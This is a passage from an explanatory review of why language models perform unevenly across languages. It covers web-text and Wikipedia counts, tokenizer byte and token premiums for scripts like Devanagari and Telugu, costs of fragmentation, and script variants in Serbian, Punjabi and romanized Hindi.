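The Czech row in Gupta and colleagues' table lists 566 million Czech Wikipedia articles instead of 566 thousand. With that corrected, their figures give 21 speakers per article for Czech and about 3,700 for Hindi. The table also puts Czech at 0.10% of crawl pages, which is almost certainly wrong, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. The share a year later was more than ten times as high, but the Czech web did not grow tenfold in that year. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics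 of content languages for websites* (2026) puts Czech at 1.0% of websites in both January 2025 and January 2026. With the right figure, Czech has more web text than any other language in the table except English, so a shortage of text is a poor explanation for the models' low Czech scores on Gupta and colleagues' teaching tasks.

Wikipedia and the crawl also rank the languages differently. Ukrainian has more than twice as many Wikipedia articles as Czech but only about half its share of crawl pages. Hindi has ten times Telugu's share of the crawl but only 1.3 times as many articles. A reported link between scores and "resource level" may therefore depend on which measure the study used.

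### What the counts miss

Common Crawl's percentages are shares of pages, so a page with two lines of Hindi counts as much as a long essay. Common Crawl counts each HTML page under its main language, as detected by a program called Compact Language Detector 2. The program can identify only 160 languages, and Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts those in non-Latin scripts. Common Crawl acknowledges that its collection has always leaned towards English.

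Estimates of Hindi's share of the web differ widely. W3Techs' *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by site elements* (2026) puts it at less than 0.1% of websites. The highest estimate comes from *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) by OBDILCI, a group that studies languages on the internet. It puts Hindi at 3.77% of the whole web, nearly 20 times its share of Common Crawl, but at only 0.75% on the million most visited sites. The estimates differ partly because the groups count different things. If OBDILCI is even roughly right, though, a developer with its own web crawler could collect far more Hindi than Common Crawl holds.

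Developers then discard much of the text they collect, including duplicates and junk. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a public dataset of web text cleaned this way. It contains 9.1 billion words of Lithuanian, 1.9 billion of Tamil and 0.9 billion of Telugu. That is about 3,000 words for each of the roughly three million Lithuanian speakers, compared with about nine for each Telugu speaker. Telugu words tend to be long, so a word count somewhat understates the amount of Telugu text, but this accounts for only a small part of the gap.

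Cleaning does not remove every error. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports that an AI agent searched the Slovak part of the dataset for Czech text and found about 32,000 suspicious documents, 0.12% of the total. About half of a sample of 17 were faulty. The search only caught documents that three language detectors all classified as Czech, but the amount of misfiled text still looks small, even though the two languages are similar.

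The kind of text that survives may matter more. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces 5.3% of the Arabic pages in the same dataset, and 7.0% of the Serbian pages in Latin script, to state media, mostly outlets under government control. The share in Russian is only 1.0% because there is so much other material. Page counts don't show these differences, nor do they separate pages that people wrote in Hindi from pages that software translated into it.

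Wikipedia article counts are even easier to inflate. The Wikipedia in Waray, a Philippine language with about 3.6 million speakers, has 1.27 million articles, more than the Persian Wikipedia. A program wrote most of them, and the site has only about 80 active editors. The number of editors is therefore a useful check on the article count. Hindi Wikipedia has 818 editors, which suggests that its low article count reflects a shortage of people writing as well as a lack of bots.

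Neither source covers the text that developers buy, commission or generate with other models. Public datasets give some idea of how much data each language has when people select training material instead of crawling for it. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares languages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Arabic has 4.1% of the world's speakers and 0.7% of crawled web pages, but datasets labelled as Arabic make up only 0.2% of the site's data by size. English has 18.5% of speakers, 42.1% of pages and 57.4% of the data. Another 35% of the data is in multilingual datasets, which may contain much Arabic, so the imbalance could be smaller than these figures suggest.

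### Tier lists

Many researchers sort languages into tiers instead of using the raw figures. The best-known list, published by Joshi and colleagues in 2020, has six classes, numbered from 0 to 5. The classes are based on both plain text and labelled data, which is text that people have marked with the right answers, such as whether a review is positive. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) uses these classes for its own languages and lists Hindi in class 4; Bengali, Tamil and Urdu in class 3; and Telugu in class 1.

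Telugu's position near the bottom poorly predicts how well recent models work in the language. Qwen3-235B does almost as well in Telugu as in English on translated exam questions. In 2020, developers usually trained a separate model for each task, so a language without labelled data for a task was unlikely to get a good model. Today's models learn mostly from unlabelled text.

Burkert and colleagues sort 30 languages into three tiers, using crawl share and two ratings of how well institutions and software support each language. They also make exceptions, placing Arabic and Korean in the top tier because the leading AI companies put special effort into them, even though Czech and Indonesian, in the middle tier, have more web text. This may well describe the real situation better than page counts do, but it also means the tiers partly reflect how developers treat a language. Using them as proof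 that scarce text causes bad results would therefore be circular.

Mortazavi and colleagues object to the single label "low-resource", which people often apply to Persian even though one public Persian collection, Matina, has 72.9 billion tokens. Persian lacks labelled data, but only for some purposes. Relative to its share of the web, it has plenty of sentences with marked-up grammar but few examples for testing whether one sentence follows from another. It is also short of material from specialist fields, and collecting more web pages would not fix either shortage.

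### Why 600 million speakers produce so little text

Hindi has about 50 times as many speakers as Czech but about a sixth as many crawl pages, so Czech has roughly 290 times as many pages per speaker.

Counting second-language speakers of Hindi explains a small part of the difference. *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026) reports that Hindi has more than 600 million speakers, of whom over 340 million are native. The others have another first language to write in. Czech still has about 160 times as many pages per person if only native Hindi speakers are counted.

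English probably accounts for much more. It is one of the languages of the Indian government, although only around 10% of Indians speak it proficiently, according to *On the First Computer Science Research Paper in an Indian Language* (2026). The people who write official documents, research and company websites come disproportionately from that tenth. Burkert and colleagues likewise attribute Tagalog's small share of crawl pages (0.010%, for about 80 million speakers) to the dominance of English on the web in the Philippines. Persian, by contrast, has about a fifth as many speakers as Hindi but three and a half times its share of pages, and Iran's government, newspapers and universities work mainly in Persian.

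Some text is also hard to count. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on AI safety testing, notes that Telugu web pages often mix Telugu script with Latin letters, which may spell English, Hindi or Telugu words. A language detector can easily mislabel such a page. Much of what people write or say online in Hindi is probably in private messages and videos, which web crawls don't reach.

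### What more text does for a model

The first million sentences of Telugu teach a model the common words and most of the grammar. The hundredth million mostly add rarer words and facts, so each extra sentence is worth less. Burkert and colleagues' translation test fits this pattern. Models translated English sentences into each of 29 languages and back again, and a panel of three other models judged how much of the meaning had survived. The scores closely followed the logarithm of each language's crawl share, with a correlation of 0.86. Roughly, that means

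score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(crawl share)

where *a* and *b* are constants. Every tenfold increase in text raises the score by the same amount, *b*. Going from Telugu's 0.02% to Hindi's 0.20% would help as much as going from 0.20% to 2%, although the second step takes ten times as much new text.

A correlation of 0.86 means that crawl share statistically accounts for about 74% of the variation in scores between languages. But the languages range from German, with 6% of pages, to Fijian and Dzongkha, with 0.0001%, and across such a wide range, national wealth or the number of schools teaching in the language might also predict the scores quite well. The correlation is also weak evidence about languages with similar shares, such as Arabic and Persian. Burkert and colleagues also find that the gap between high- and low-resource languages is smaller in newer models, which is hard to attribute to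 web shares because they barely change.

One thing that developers can change is how often the model sees each language. A common method raises every language's share of the available text, *q*, to a power α between 0 and 1, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

*p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ^α / Σⱼ *q*ⱼ^α

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of language *i* in training. With α = 1, the model trains on about 2,000 times as much English as Telugu, based on crawl shares. With α = 0.3, the ratio falls to about ten. But the model then has to train on the same Telugu pages repeatedly, learning less each time, and the extra Telugu replaces fresh English text.

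Text in related languages also helps. Shani and colleagues note that models generally do better in languages structurally similar to the main training languages. Ukrainian therefore probably benefits from Russian, which has 6.5% of crawl pages. Telugu has no relative with a comparable share, since Tamil, from the same family, has only 0.049%. The gap in useful text between Ukrainian and Telugu is thus likely to be larger than the gap between their own crawl shares.

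### When languages get in each other's way

Adding a language can also make a model worse at the others, which is called interference or negative transfer. Because all languages share the same parameters, a training step that improves the model's Telugu may change parameters that matter for its English. Shani and colleagues' survey attributes interference to models having to handle more variety than their size allows. Training steps for very different languages then push the parameters in opposite directions, and the resulting values suit neither language.

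Interference would help explain why small models fall so far behind in Yoruba while large ones hardly do. It can't be the only reason, because a small model also retains less of anything rare in its training data, even when no other languages take up capacity. Extra size doesn't always help much either: the Qwen3 models' Hindi gap narrowed only slowly as the models got larger.

Developers can reduce interference without making the whole model larger. They can add adapters, small sets of extra parameters that only one language or group of languages uses, or let similar languages share more parameters than dissimilar ones. With either method, Slovak training data can improve the model's Czech without Czech and Telugu sharing all their parameters.

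### Is it only a matter of volume?

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) argues that models are less accurate and less useful in the languages of poorer countries because they learn from internet text, and little of it is in these languages, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. The World Bank recommends investing in more text and in these countries' ability to develop AI themselves.

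The volume of web text can't fully explain the score gaps between languages, because models from different developers have the same web to draw on but show very different gaps. Ukrainian's share of crawled web pages is about 30 times Telugu's. On the same exam questions, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 37 points higher in Ukrainian than in Telugu, while Qwen3-235B scored less than one point higher. Qwen3-235B is much larger and reasoned at length before answering, and its developer may also have used more Telugu text, including text that isn't on the public web. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out the volume of text each model trained on as the sole cause.

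Shani and colleagues attribute performance gaps between languages to developers' choices rather than to the languages themselves, and they show how the evidence that some languages are inherently harder for models has weakened. In an early study of 21 languages, models did worse in languages whose words take many different endings. Most of this effect disappeared when later researchers controlled for how the tokenizer split words and how much text the model actually saw.

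This is strong evidence against the idea that Telugu or Hindi is inherently difficult, but weaker evidence against the volume argument, because the amount of text a model sees is still a matter of volume even when a developer decides it. The main disagreement is over what to do first. Telugu has almost a billion words of cleaned web text, so better sampling and a better tokenizer could help a lot even without new text. Fijian has about 1,700 Wikipedia articles and one crawl page in a million, so someone has to write or digitise more text first.

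## From writing to tokens: what each script costs a model

A better tokenizer could improve how models handle Telugu even without new training text, because most models split a Telugu sentence into many more tokens than its English translation. The extra tokens come from two steps. The computer stores each character as one or more bytes, and the tokenizer then joins the bytes into tokens.

### From characters to bytes

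Nearly all text on the web uses UTF-8, an encoding that stores each character in one to four bytes. Plain Latin letters, digits and common punctuation take one byte each, because UTF-8 kept their codes from ASCII, an American standard from the 1960s. Letters such as č take two bytes, as do the basic Cyrillic and Arabic letters, and every Devanagari or Telugu sign takes three.

| Word | Language | Characters | Bytes |
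|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | English | 5 | 5 |
| čeština ("Czech") | Czech | 7 | 9 |
| мова ("language") | Ukrainian | 4 | 8 |
| كتاب ("book") | Arabic | 4 | 8 |
| ọjọ́ ("day") | Yoruba | 4 | 9 |
| हिन्दी ("Hindi") | Hindi | 6 | 18 |
| తెలుగు ("Telugu") | Telugu | 6 | 18 |

The vowel marks and the virama in हिन्दी count as separate characters, at three bytes each. Arabic saves some bytes by leaving out short vowels. Some Latin-script letters also take several bytes. The Yoruba ọ takes three, and a tone mark over it adds two more.

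A word with many bytes can still take few tokens. If a tokenizer has a token for the whole word हिन्दी, the word is one token, the same as "Hindi". But building that token takes 17 joins instead of four, and a tokenizer learns only the joins that are frequent in its training text.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers learn which tokens to merge through byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with the 256 possible bytes as its only tokens. It then counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the training text, makes the most frequent pair a new token, replaces that pair everywhere and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, now often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

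Suppose the training text contains *the* six times, *then* three times, *hen* twice and мова once. BPE joins tokens only within words, so the first four steps are:

| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 11 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 9 | the |
| 3 | the + n | 3 | then |
| 4 | he + n | 2 | hen |

If the developer stops here, each English word is a single token. The Ukrainian word мова is still eight tokens, because none of its byte pairs occurred more than once. If мова had appeared twelve times, one of its pairs would have been merged first. Words in a script that is rare in the training text stay split into fragments for the same reason. Some of these fragments aren't whole letters, because BPE counts bytes and can join the end of one character to the start of the next.

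In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) shows that Gemma 2 splits the Ukrainian word відповідальність ("responsibility") into four tokens, roughly *vid-povi-dal-nist*, while Qwen3 splits it into nine. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 both have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, but Llama splits the word into four and DeepSeek into eight, so a small vocabulary isn't the main reason for the higher counts. Ovcharov attributes the difference to how many of the learned joins are Cyrillic.

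### A rule that cuts Indian words apart

Brahmic scripts have a further problem with how tokenizers cut text into words. This happens before BPE starts, and BPE never joins anything across a cut. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, treated an unbroken run of letters as a word, and many later tokenizers copied this rule. But Unicode classifies Brahmic vowel signs and the virama as marks, not letters, so the rule cuts हिन्दी into six pieces of one character each. The word therefore takes at least six tokens, however much Hindi the tokenizer was trained on.

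Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, ran into this problem while building a tokenizer for Nepali, which also uses Devanagari. They first assumed they had too little Nepali text, but adding more made no difference. In a systematic test, raising the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95% changed the number of tokens per word by only 1.7%. Once they let words include marks as well as letters, the same increase changed the number by 33.9%.

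They then trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this rule, with half of the training text in the language concerned.

| Language | Tokens per word, letters only | Tokens per word, letters and marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| Bengali | 4.73 | 1.50 |
| Nepali | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| Tamil | 6.85 | 1.77 |

English text needed about 2% more tokens after the change, because whole Indian words now took up places in the vocabulary. The rule does not affect Latin or Cyrillic text, and it harms Arabic only when the text includes the optional vowel marks.

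This is the clearest case of a script causing a problem by itself, although the fault lies in a line of code rather than in Devanagari. GPT-4o's tokenizer already has the corrected rule, but Regmi and colleagues found the letters-only rule in 63.3% of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face. Correcting the rule is also not enough if the tokenizer was trained on little text in the script. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has the corrected rule but still uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word.

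### What the premium costs

The token premium compares two versions of the same text under the same tokenizer:

premium = tokens in the other language / tokens in English

*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) compares translations of 120 short texts, written for beginners learning the programming language Python, into five languages. A model's context window is the most text it can handle at once. The last column shows how much English-equivalent text fits into a window of 128,000 tokens.

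| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Usable context with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 | 89,000 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 | 82,000 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 | 74,000 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 | 61,000 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 54,000 |

The usable context is the window divided by the premium. At Bengali's premium of 1.56, a 128,000-token window holds the equivalent of about 82,000 tokens of English text. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, a window of the same size would hold the equivalent of only about 28,000. A tutoring program with that tokenizer would have to drop the start of a Bengali conversation much sooner than the start of an English one.

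Yoruba has the highest premium with GPT-4o's tokenizer even though it uses Latin script, so Latin script doesn't guarantee a low token count. Yoruba's dotted letters and tone marks are a likely cause of its high premium. The exact figure is uncertain because the Yoruba, Arabic and Tamil texts are machine translations that Roy and colleagues checked only for obvious faults.

Bengali speakers reviewed the Bengali texts, but the texts probably understate the premium for ordinary prose because, like real programming lessons, they keep error names such as TypeError in English, which adds the same few tokens to both versions. In the texts written mostly in Bengali letters, the average premium was between 1.79 and 2.11, depending on their length.

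Companies usually charge per token, so a premium of 1.56 makes the same text 56% more expensive. At GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens, a thousand of these short Bengali requests cost only 7 cents more than the English ones, but the premium matters more for a large service. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, considers an assistant that handles a million queries a month, with 1,000 words in each question and each answer. With GPT-5's tokenizer and output tokens at $10 per million, it would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $339,000 in Yoruba, assuming that a text has the same number of words in both languages.

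The extra tokens also make users wait longer. A model writes one token at a time, so if each token takes equally long, an answer that takes 10 seconds in English takes about 16 seconds in Bengali with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 45 with Qwen2.5's.

Estimates of the computing cost are sometimes too high. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that doubling the number of tokens quadruples training cost and time. This is true of attention, in which the model compares every token with the others in the sequence, but the rest of the computation only doubles. Developers also normally cut training text into sequences of fixed length, so twice as many tokens means roughly twice the cost.

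*The Script Tax* (Dixit and Dixit, 2026) reports an even larger effect. Two older models ran 16.5 times slower when the same sentences were spelled in a way that needed about 3.4 times as many tokens. Even if all the computation grew with the square of the number of tokens, the slowdown would be less than twelvefold, so something else in the set-up must have contributed.

### Tokenizers in current use

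In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that the same content could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Somide, who cites that figure, tested 11 tokenizers on 19 African languages in June 2026. The largest token premium was 8.92, for text in N'Ko, a West African script. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so the GPT-4o column in the table above also applies to GPT-5.

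Somide calculates the premium from tokens per word, not tokens per text. By this measure, Yoruba's premium fell from 2.55 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.85 with GPT-5's, well below the 2.37 Roy and colleagues found for the same tokenizer. The two studies used different texts, but the calculation also matters because tokens per word leaves out any extra words Yoruba needs to express the same thing.

In Ukrainian, the same shortcut probably errs in the other direction. Averaging over six tokenizers, Ovcharov found 2.66 tokens per word in Ukrainian, 2.28 in Czech and 1.23 in English, and concluded that Ukrainian needs 2.2 times as many tokens as English. The real ratio is likely to be lower, because Ukrainian has no articles and often uses case endings where English uses prepositions, so a Ukrainian translation usually has fewer words.

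Cyrillic probably doesn't explain the difference between Ukrainian and Czech, because Bulgarian also uses Cyrillic and needs only 2.33 tokens per word, hardly more than Czech. Ovcharov attributes the difference to a shortage of Ukrainian text, since three large public training collections contain between 1.2 and 3 times as much Czech as Ukrainian.

Telugu still needs far more tokens than any of these. *IndicDBBench* (2026) is a test in which models turn questions into database queries. The questions took on average 6.0 times as many tokens in Telugu as in English, and 8.7 times as many with Meta's Llama tokenizer. Llama's tokens held an average of only 0.66 Telugu characters each, which means the tokenizer split many characters into separate bytes.

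Anthropic and Google don't publish the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini. Somide argues that outsiders therefore can't audit them properly. But both companies let users count the tokens in a text, so users can work out a premium by dividing a document's token count by that of its English translation.

### Does fragmentation make the answers worse?

Fragmentation could lower accuracy in two ways. If a developer sets each language's share of the training data in tokens, a language with a premium of four gets a quarter as much text for the same share. And if the tokens don't match meaningful parts of words, the model may be less able to apply what it learned about one form of a word to another.

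In two studies, models tended to score lower in languages that need more tokens. Lundin and colleagues compared tokens per word with accuracy on exam questions in African languages, for ten models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, but only 12 of the results were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The results are also not independent, because they come from the same languages. In *IndicDBBench*, accuracy fell further below the English level in languages with higher token premiums, with a correlation of 0.70.

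Languages with little text on the web may get both bad tokenization and badly trained models, so the two could occur together even if tokenization did no harm. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. Their results show that factors other than tokenization matter a great deal. DeepSeek-V3 scored 34.4 points lower in the African languages than in English, whereas DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same tokenizer, scored only 22.9 points lower.

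Somide found almost no relationship between the premium and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages (correlation 0.04). Amharic, which has its own script, had a premium of 7.36 and an average score of 59.3%, while Wolof, in Latin script, had a premium of 1.52 and scored 37.0%. Somide concludes that developers can switch to a model whose tokenizer has lower premiums without expecting worse answers. The study doesn't support this conclusion, because it compares languages within one model, not different tokenizers.

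Khan and K S (*PolyRoute*, November 2026) tested two small models on 322 customer messages in 12 languages. The models had to assign each message to billing, technical support or neither, choosing between the options without writing any text. Across the languages, the correlation between tokens per character and accuracy was −0.34 for the mainly English model and −0.17 for the multilingual one. With only 12 languages, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, though Khan and K S don't rule out a moderate effect.

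However, tokens per character is a poor substitute for the premium. A Chinese character carries far more meaning than a Latin letter, so Chinese ranks among the most fragmented languages by this measure even though its messages are short. The mainly English model needed the most tokens per message for Bengali, Tamil, Hindi and Arabic, typically between 94 and 160, and at most 60 for any other language. Its accuracy was 32% in Arabic and 38% in the three Indian languages together, but at least 64% in the remaining language groups. This model was therefore least accurate in the languages that needed the most tokens per message, although it may also have been trained on little text in those languages.

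The multilingual model is better evidence against the claim. It needed more tokens for a typical Arabic message than for a Hindi one (46 and 39) but was right 89% of the time in Arabic and 56% in Hindi. The samples had only about 28 messages per language, written by another language model and not translations of one another. Still, a 33-point lead for the language that needed more tokens is hard to reconcile with tokenization as the main cause.

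Qwen3 is an even stronger counterexample. Signe, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) found in *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* that Qwen3's tokenizer produces 6.3 times as many tokens for Telugu text as one designed for Telugu alone. Yet with reasoning turned on, Qwen3-235B did almost as well in Telugu as in English on translated exam questions, so a large model can evidently learn to work with words split into many small pieces.

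Experiments that change only the tokenizer are more informative than correlations. Regmi and colleagues trained three small models, each with 268 million parameters, that differed only in their tokenizers. With the same amount of computing, the corrected rule for vowel signs improved prediction of Nepali text by 4.43%. The model with the corrected rule still predicted better when the model with the old rule was trained on the same amount of text, which took 1.59 times as much computing. Fragmentation therefore does some harm, at least in small models, but a 4% improvement in predicting text may not noticeably improve answers.

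*LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) kept the vocabulary of two small models and changed only how the tokenizer split words into tokens. In the four Latin-script languages tested, the new splits matched the meaningful parts of words more often. But after further training, the models' grammatical judgements changed significantly in only one of nine comparisons. The models had already learned from the old splits, so the experiment doesn't show what better splits would achieve from the start of training. It also provides little evidence about Brahmic scripts, because a vocabulary with few tokens in a script allows few alternative splits.

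The best evidence that tokenization causes gaps between languages is still the finding, in studies collected by Shani and colleagues, that the gaps shrink once researchers control for how words are split. But some of those studies corrected for the extra bytes that some scripts need, which also gives the disadvantaged languages more text. Signe and colleagues call the effect of shorter token sequences on quality contentious, because some studies found gains and others didn't.

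On this evidence, fragmentation probably makes small models somewhat worse and training less efficient, but it explains little of the accuracy gap in the strongest models. It certainly raises cost and waiting time, because more tokens take more computing.

### Larger vocabularies

The most direct fix is to add tokens for the neglected languages. From Llama 3.1 to Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens and used ten times as much non-English text. Somide found that the average premium fell from 9.26 to 3.24 for the two Ethiopian languages tested, and from 2.22 to 2.00 for the Latin-script African languages.

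A larger vocabulary helps little if the added tokens are in other scripts. Gemma 4 has 262,000 tokens and a premium of 8.73 for N'Ko, whereas Qwen3 has about 152,000 and a premium of 5.96. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) presents a tokenizer with 131,000 tokens that ranks ahead of the one in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B for Indian languages, although the latter has one and a half times as many tokens.

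Developers can also extend an existing tokenizer. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an extension for eight Indian languages that reduced tokens per word by 38.6% on average. The count fell from 3.96 to 2.37 in Telugu and from 2.05 to 1.66 in Hindi. A larger extension reduced it further, but the developers rejected that version because it would have needed a second table of parameters for the new tokens and made one language worse.

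Every token in a model's vocabulary needs its own parameters, and in a small model these can be a large share of the total. Signe and colleagues report that the 256,000-token vocabulary of the smallest Gemma 2 model takes up 22% of its parameters. A larger vocabulary also slows the model down, because the model has to calculate a probability for every token at each step.

### Modular vocabularies

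A modular vocabulary avoids this by letting users load only the tokens for the languages they need. Combining separate vocabularies is hard because BPE applies its joins in the order it learned them. Meister and colleagues give the example of the German word *Rathaus* ("town hall"). A tokenizer trained mostly on English joins *t* and *h* early, so it can't split the word into *Rat* and *haus* even if it has both tokens.

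Signe and colleagues therefore train the tokenizer on one language after another, so that each new join builds on earlier ones. The tokenizer keeps a list of 24,000 tokens for each language. Telugu text takes 1% more tokens with its Telugu list than with a tokenizer made for Telugu alone, and 61% more with Gemma 3's tokenizer. In a 30-billion-parameter model, processing Telugu text took 6.6 times as long with Qwen3's tokenizer as with a dedicated one. With the separate language lists, speed stayed within 4% of that of dedicated tokenizers in every language.

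Signe and colleagues train the model with different combinations of lists and report that its accuracy remains competitive with that of ordinary models. But they built the Telugu version only to measure length and speed, so it doesn't show how good the answers would be in Telugu. The method also can't be used on existing models, because a model has to be trained this way from the start. Lists with few tokens in common might also make it harder for a model to use in one script what it learned in another.

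### Other encodings and models without tokenizers

Another approach is to replace UTF-8. An encoding called MYTE assigns codes to meaningful parts of words instead of single characters, which makes the lengths of encoded text more equal across languages. Shani and colleagues conclude that such encodings reduce the disadvantage of some scripts but don't remove it.

Some models have no tokenizer. Google's ByT5 reads bytes, so no developer has to decide which languages get the most tokens. But UTF-8 uses 18 bytes for हिन्दी and five for "Hindi", a ratio of 3.6. CANINE, another Google model, reads Unicode characters, which lowers the ratio to six to five. Both kinds of model have to process sequences three to five times as long, by Ovcharov's estimate, which makes them slower in every language, including English. Reading bytes could even widen the gap between Hindi and English, since GPT-4o's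 tokenizer uses only 1.72 times as many tokens for Hindi as for equivalent English text.

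## The same language written in two scripts

Languages written in two scripts, such as Serbian and Punjabi, offer the best available test of how script itself affects a model's performance. Serbs write their word for "language" as both језик and *jezik*, and a simple program can convert almost any Serbian text from one script to the other. If a model answers a question correctly in one script and wrongly in the other, the difference cannot come from grammar or a bad translation.

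Training data usually contains more text in one script than in the other, and often text of a different kind, such as newspapers in Devanagari but chat messages in romanized Hindi. The tokenizer also splits the two versions differently. A performance gap between scripts therefore includes the effects of training data and tokenization as well as any effect of the characters themselves.

### Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin

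Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, examined the internal activity of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as they read Serbian in both scripts. The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic. Karne recorded the features active at the last token of each sentence and compared pairs of sentences:

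overlap = features active in both / features active in at least one

The test used 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence.

| Pair of sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 |
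| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

If every sentence activated 100 features, two sentences with an overlap of 0.58 would share 73 features, and two with an overlap of 0.28 would share 44. Changing the script altered the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence did, although according to Karne the two scripts share no tokens.

In the smallest model, the same sentence in two scripts had an overlap of 0.50, only slightly more than the 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest model, the gap was much wider, with overlaps of 0.65 and 0.21.

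Serbian is a favourable case because people use both scripts every day, so training data probably contains plenty of each. The sample of thirty sentences is also small. Shared features don't guarantee equally good answers, and Karne did not test answer quality.

### Punjabi in three scripts

Punjabi speakers in India write in Gurmukhi, a Brahmic script, and those in Pakistan in Shahmukhi, a form of the Arabic script. Many people abroad and online use Latin letters. Singh, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Not Truly Multilingual*, wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures in all three scripts and gave 375 of them to ten models. The models had to copy out the correct option, not just name its letter. These are the results for seven of them:

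| Model | Gurmukhi | Shahmukhi | Latin | Right in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.9% | 88.5% | 92.3% | 85.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 84.5% | 90.1% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.7% | 86.9% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 83.5% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 62.1% | 45.9% | 60.3% | 27.5% |
| Kimi-VL | 51.2% | 48.5% | 59.7% | 24.8% |

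The four commercial models, at the top, have gaps of 4 to 7 points between their best and worst scripts, compared with 16 for Llama. But Grok makes almost twice as many errors in Shahmukhi as in Gurmukhi (15.5 and 8.0 per hundred questions).

Shahmukhi was the worst script for nine of the ten models, even though more people use it than Gurmukhi (about 60 million versus 50 million). Singh, Pawar and colleagues think models have seen more Gurmukhi because it is more common on the web, but acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this exposure from the effects of tokenization or the script itself.

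They also propose the last column as a standard measure of how consistent a model is across scripts. It is hard to interpret, because a model with low confidence in an answer may give a different one after any change to the question, not only a change of script. Comparing these results with those for three wordings of each question in one script would show how much of the inconsistency comes from script. Successes in the three scripts are not independent, though. If they were, GPT-4o would have been right in all three on 68.5% of the questions, not 78.1%.

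The researchers also asked the questions without the pictures. Latin then became the worst script for both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o scored 62.4% in Latin and 74.1% in Gurmukhi, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 58.4% and 74.3%. Some of these answers must be guesses, since many of the questions need the picture. Still, a text-only chatbot may handle romanized Punjabi considerably worse than the table suggests.

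Singh, Pawar and colleagues suspect that models tie some of their knowledge to one script. Another of their experiments is evidence against this, at least for the commercial models. With three solved examples in a different script from the question, their average accuracy was between 98% and 101% of what it was with three in the same script. But Llama's accuracy on Shahmukhi questions was only 67% as high with Gurmukhi examples as with Shahmukhi ones.

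A model can also infer something about the user from the script. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina, 2026) reports that GPT-4o concentrated on Sikh features of a festival picture when asked in Gurmukhi and on Islamic ones when asked in Shahmukhi. This is a sensible guess about who is asking, but it can cause errors when the picture already contains the answer.

### Romanized Hindi, Urdu and Nepali

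Many South Asians type their languages in Latin letters. These spellings aren't standardized, so a Nepali speaker may write the word for "food" as *khana* or *khaana*. Models generally do worse with such text than with text in the native script.

*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five open-weight models understand what people imply in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. For example, a woman who answers an invitation with *dekhte hain, try karungi* ("let's see, I'll try") is politely declining, but models predicted that she would come. The models scored 76.5% overall in native scripts and 70.6% in Latin letters, though the difference varied widely by model and language.

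The researchers chose Latin letters for their main test because people type that way, and because Jaavid and colleagues had found in 2024 that romanization cut the number of tokens by a factor of two to four without making results worse. Romanization may have saved tokens here too, but it did not lead to better answers.

The loss can matter in practice. Singh, Pawar and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Khullar and colleagues, models sorting health queries in Hindi and Urdu did worse when the queries were romanized. The models' F1 scores, which fall with both missed cases and false alarms, dropped by 5 to 12 points.

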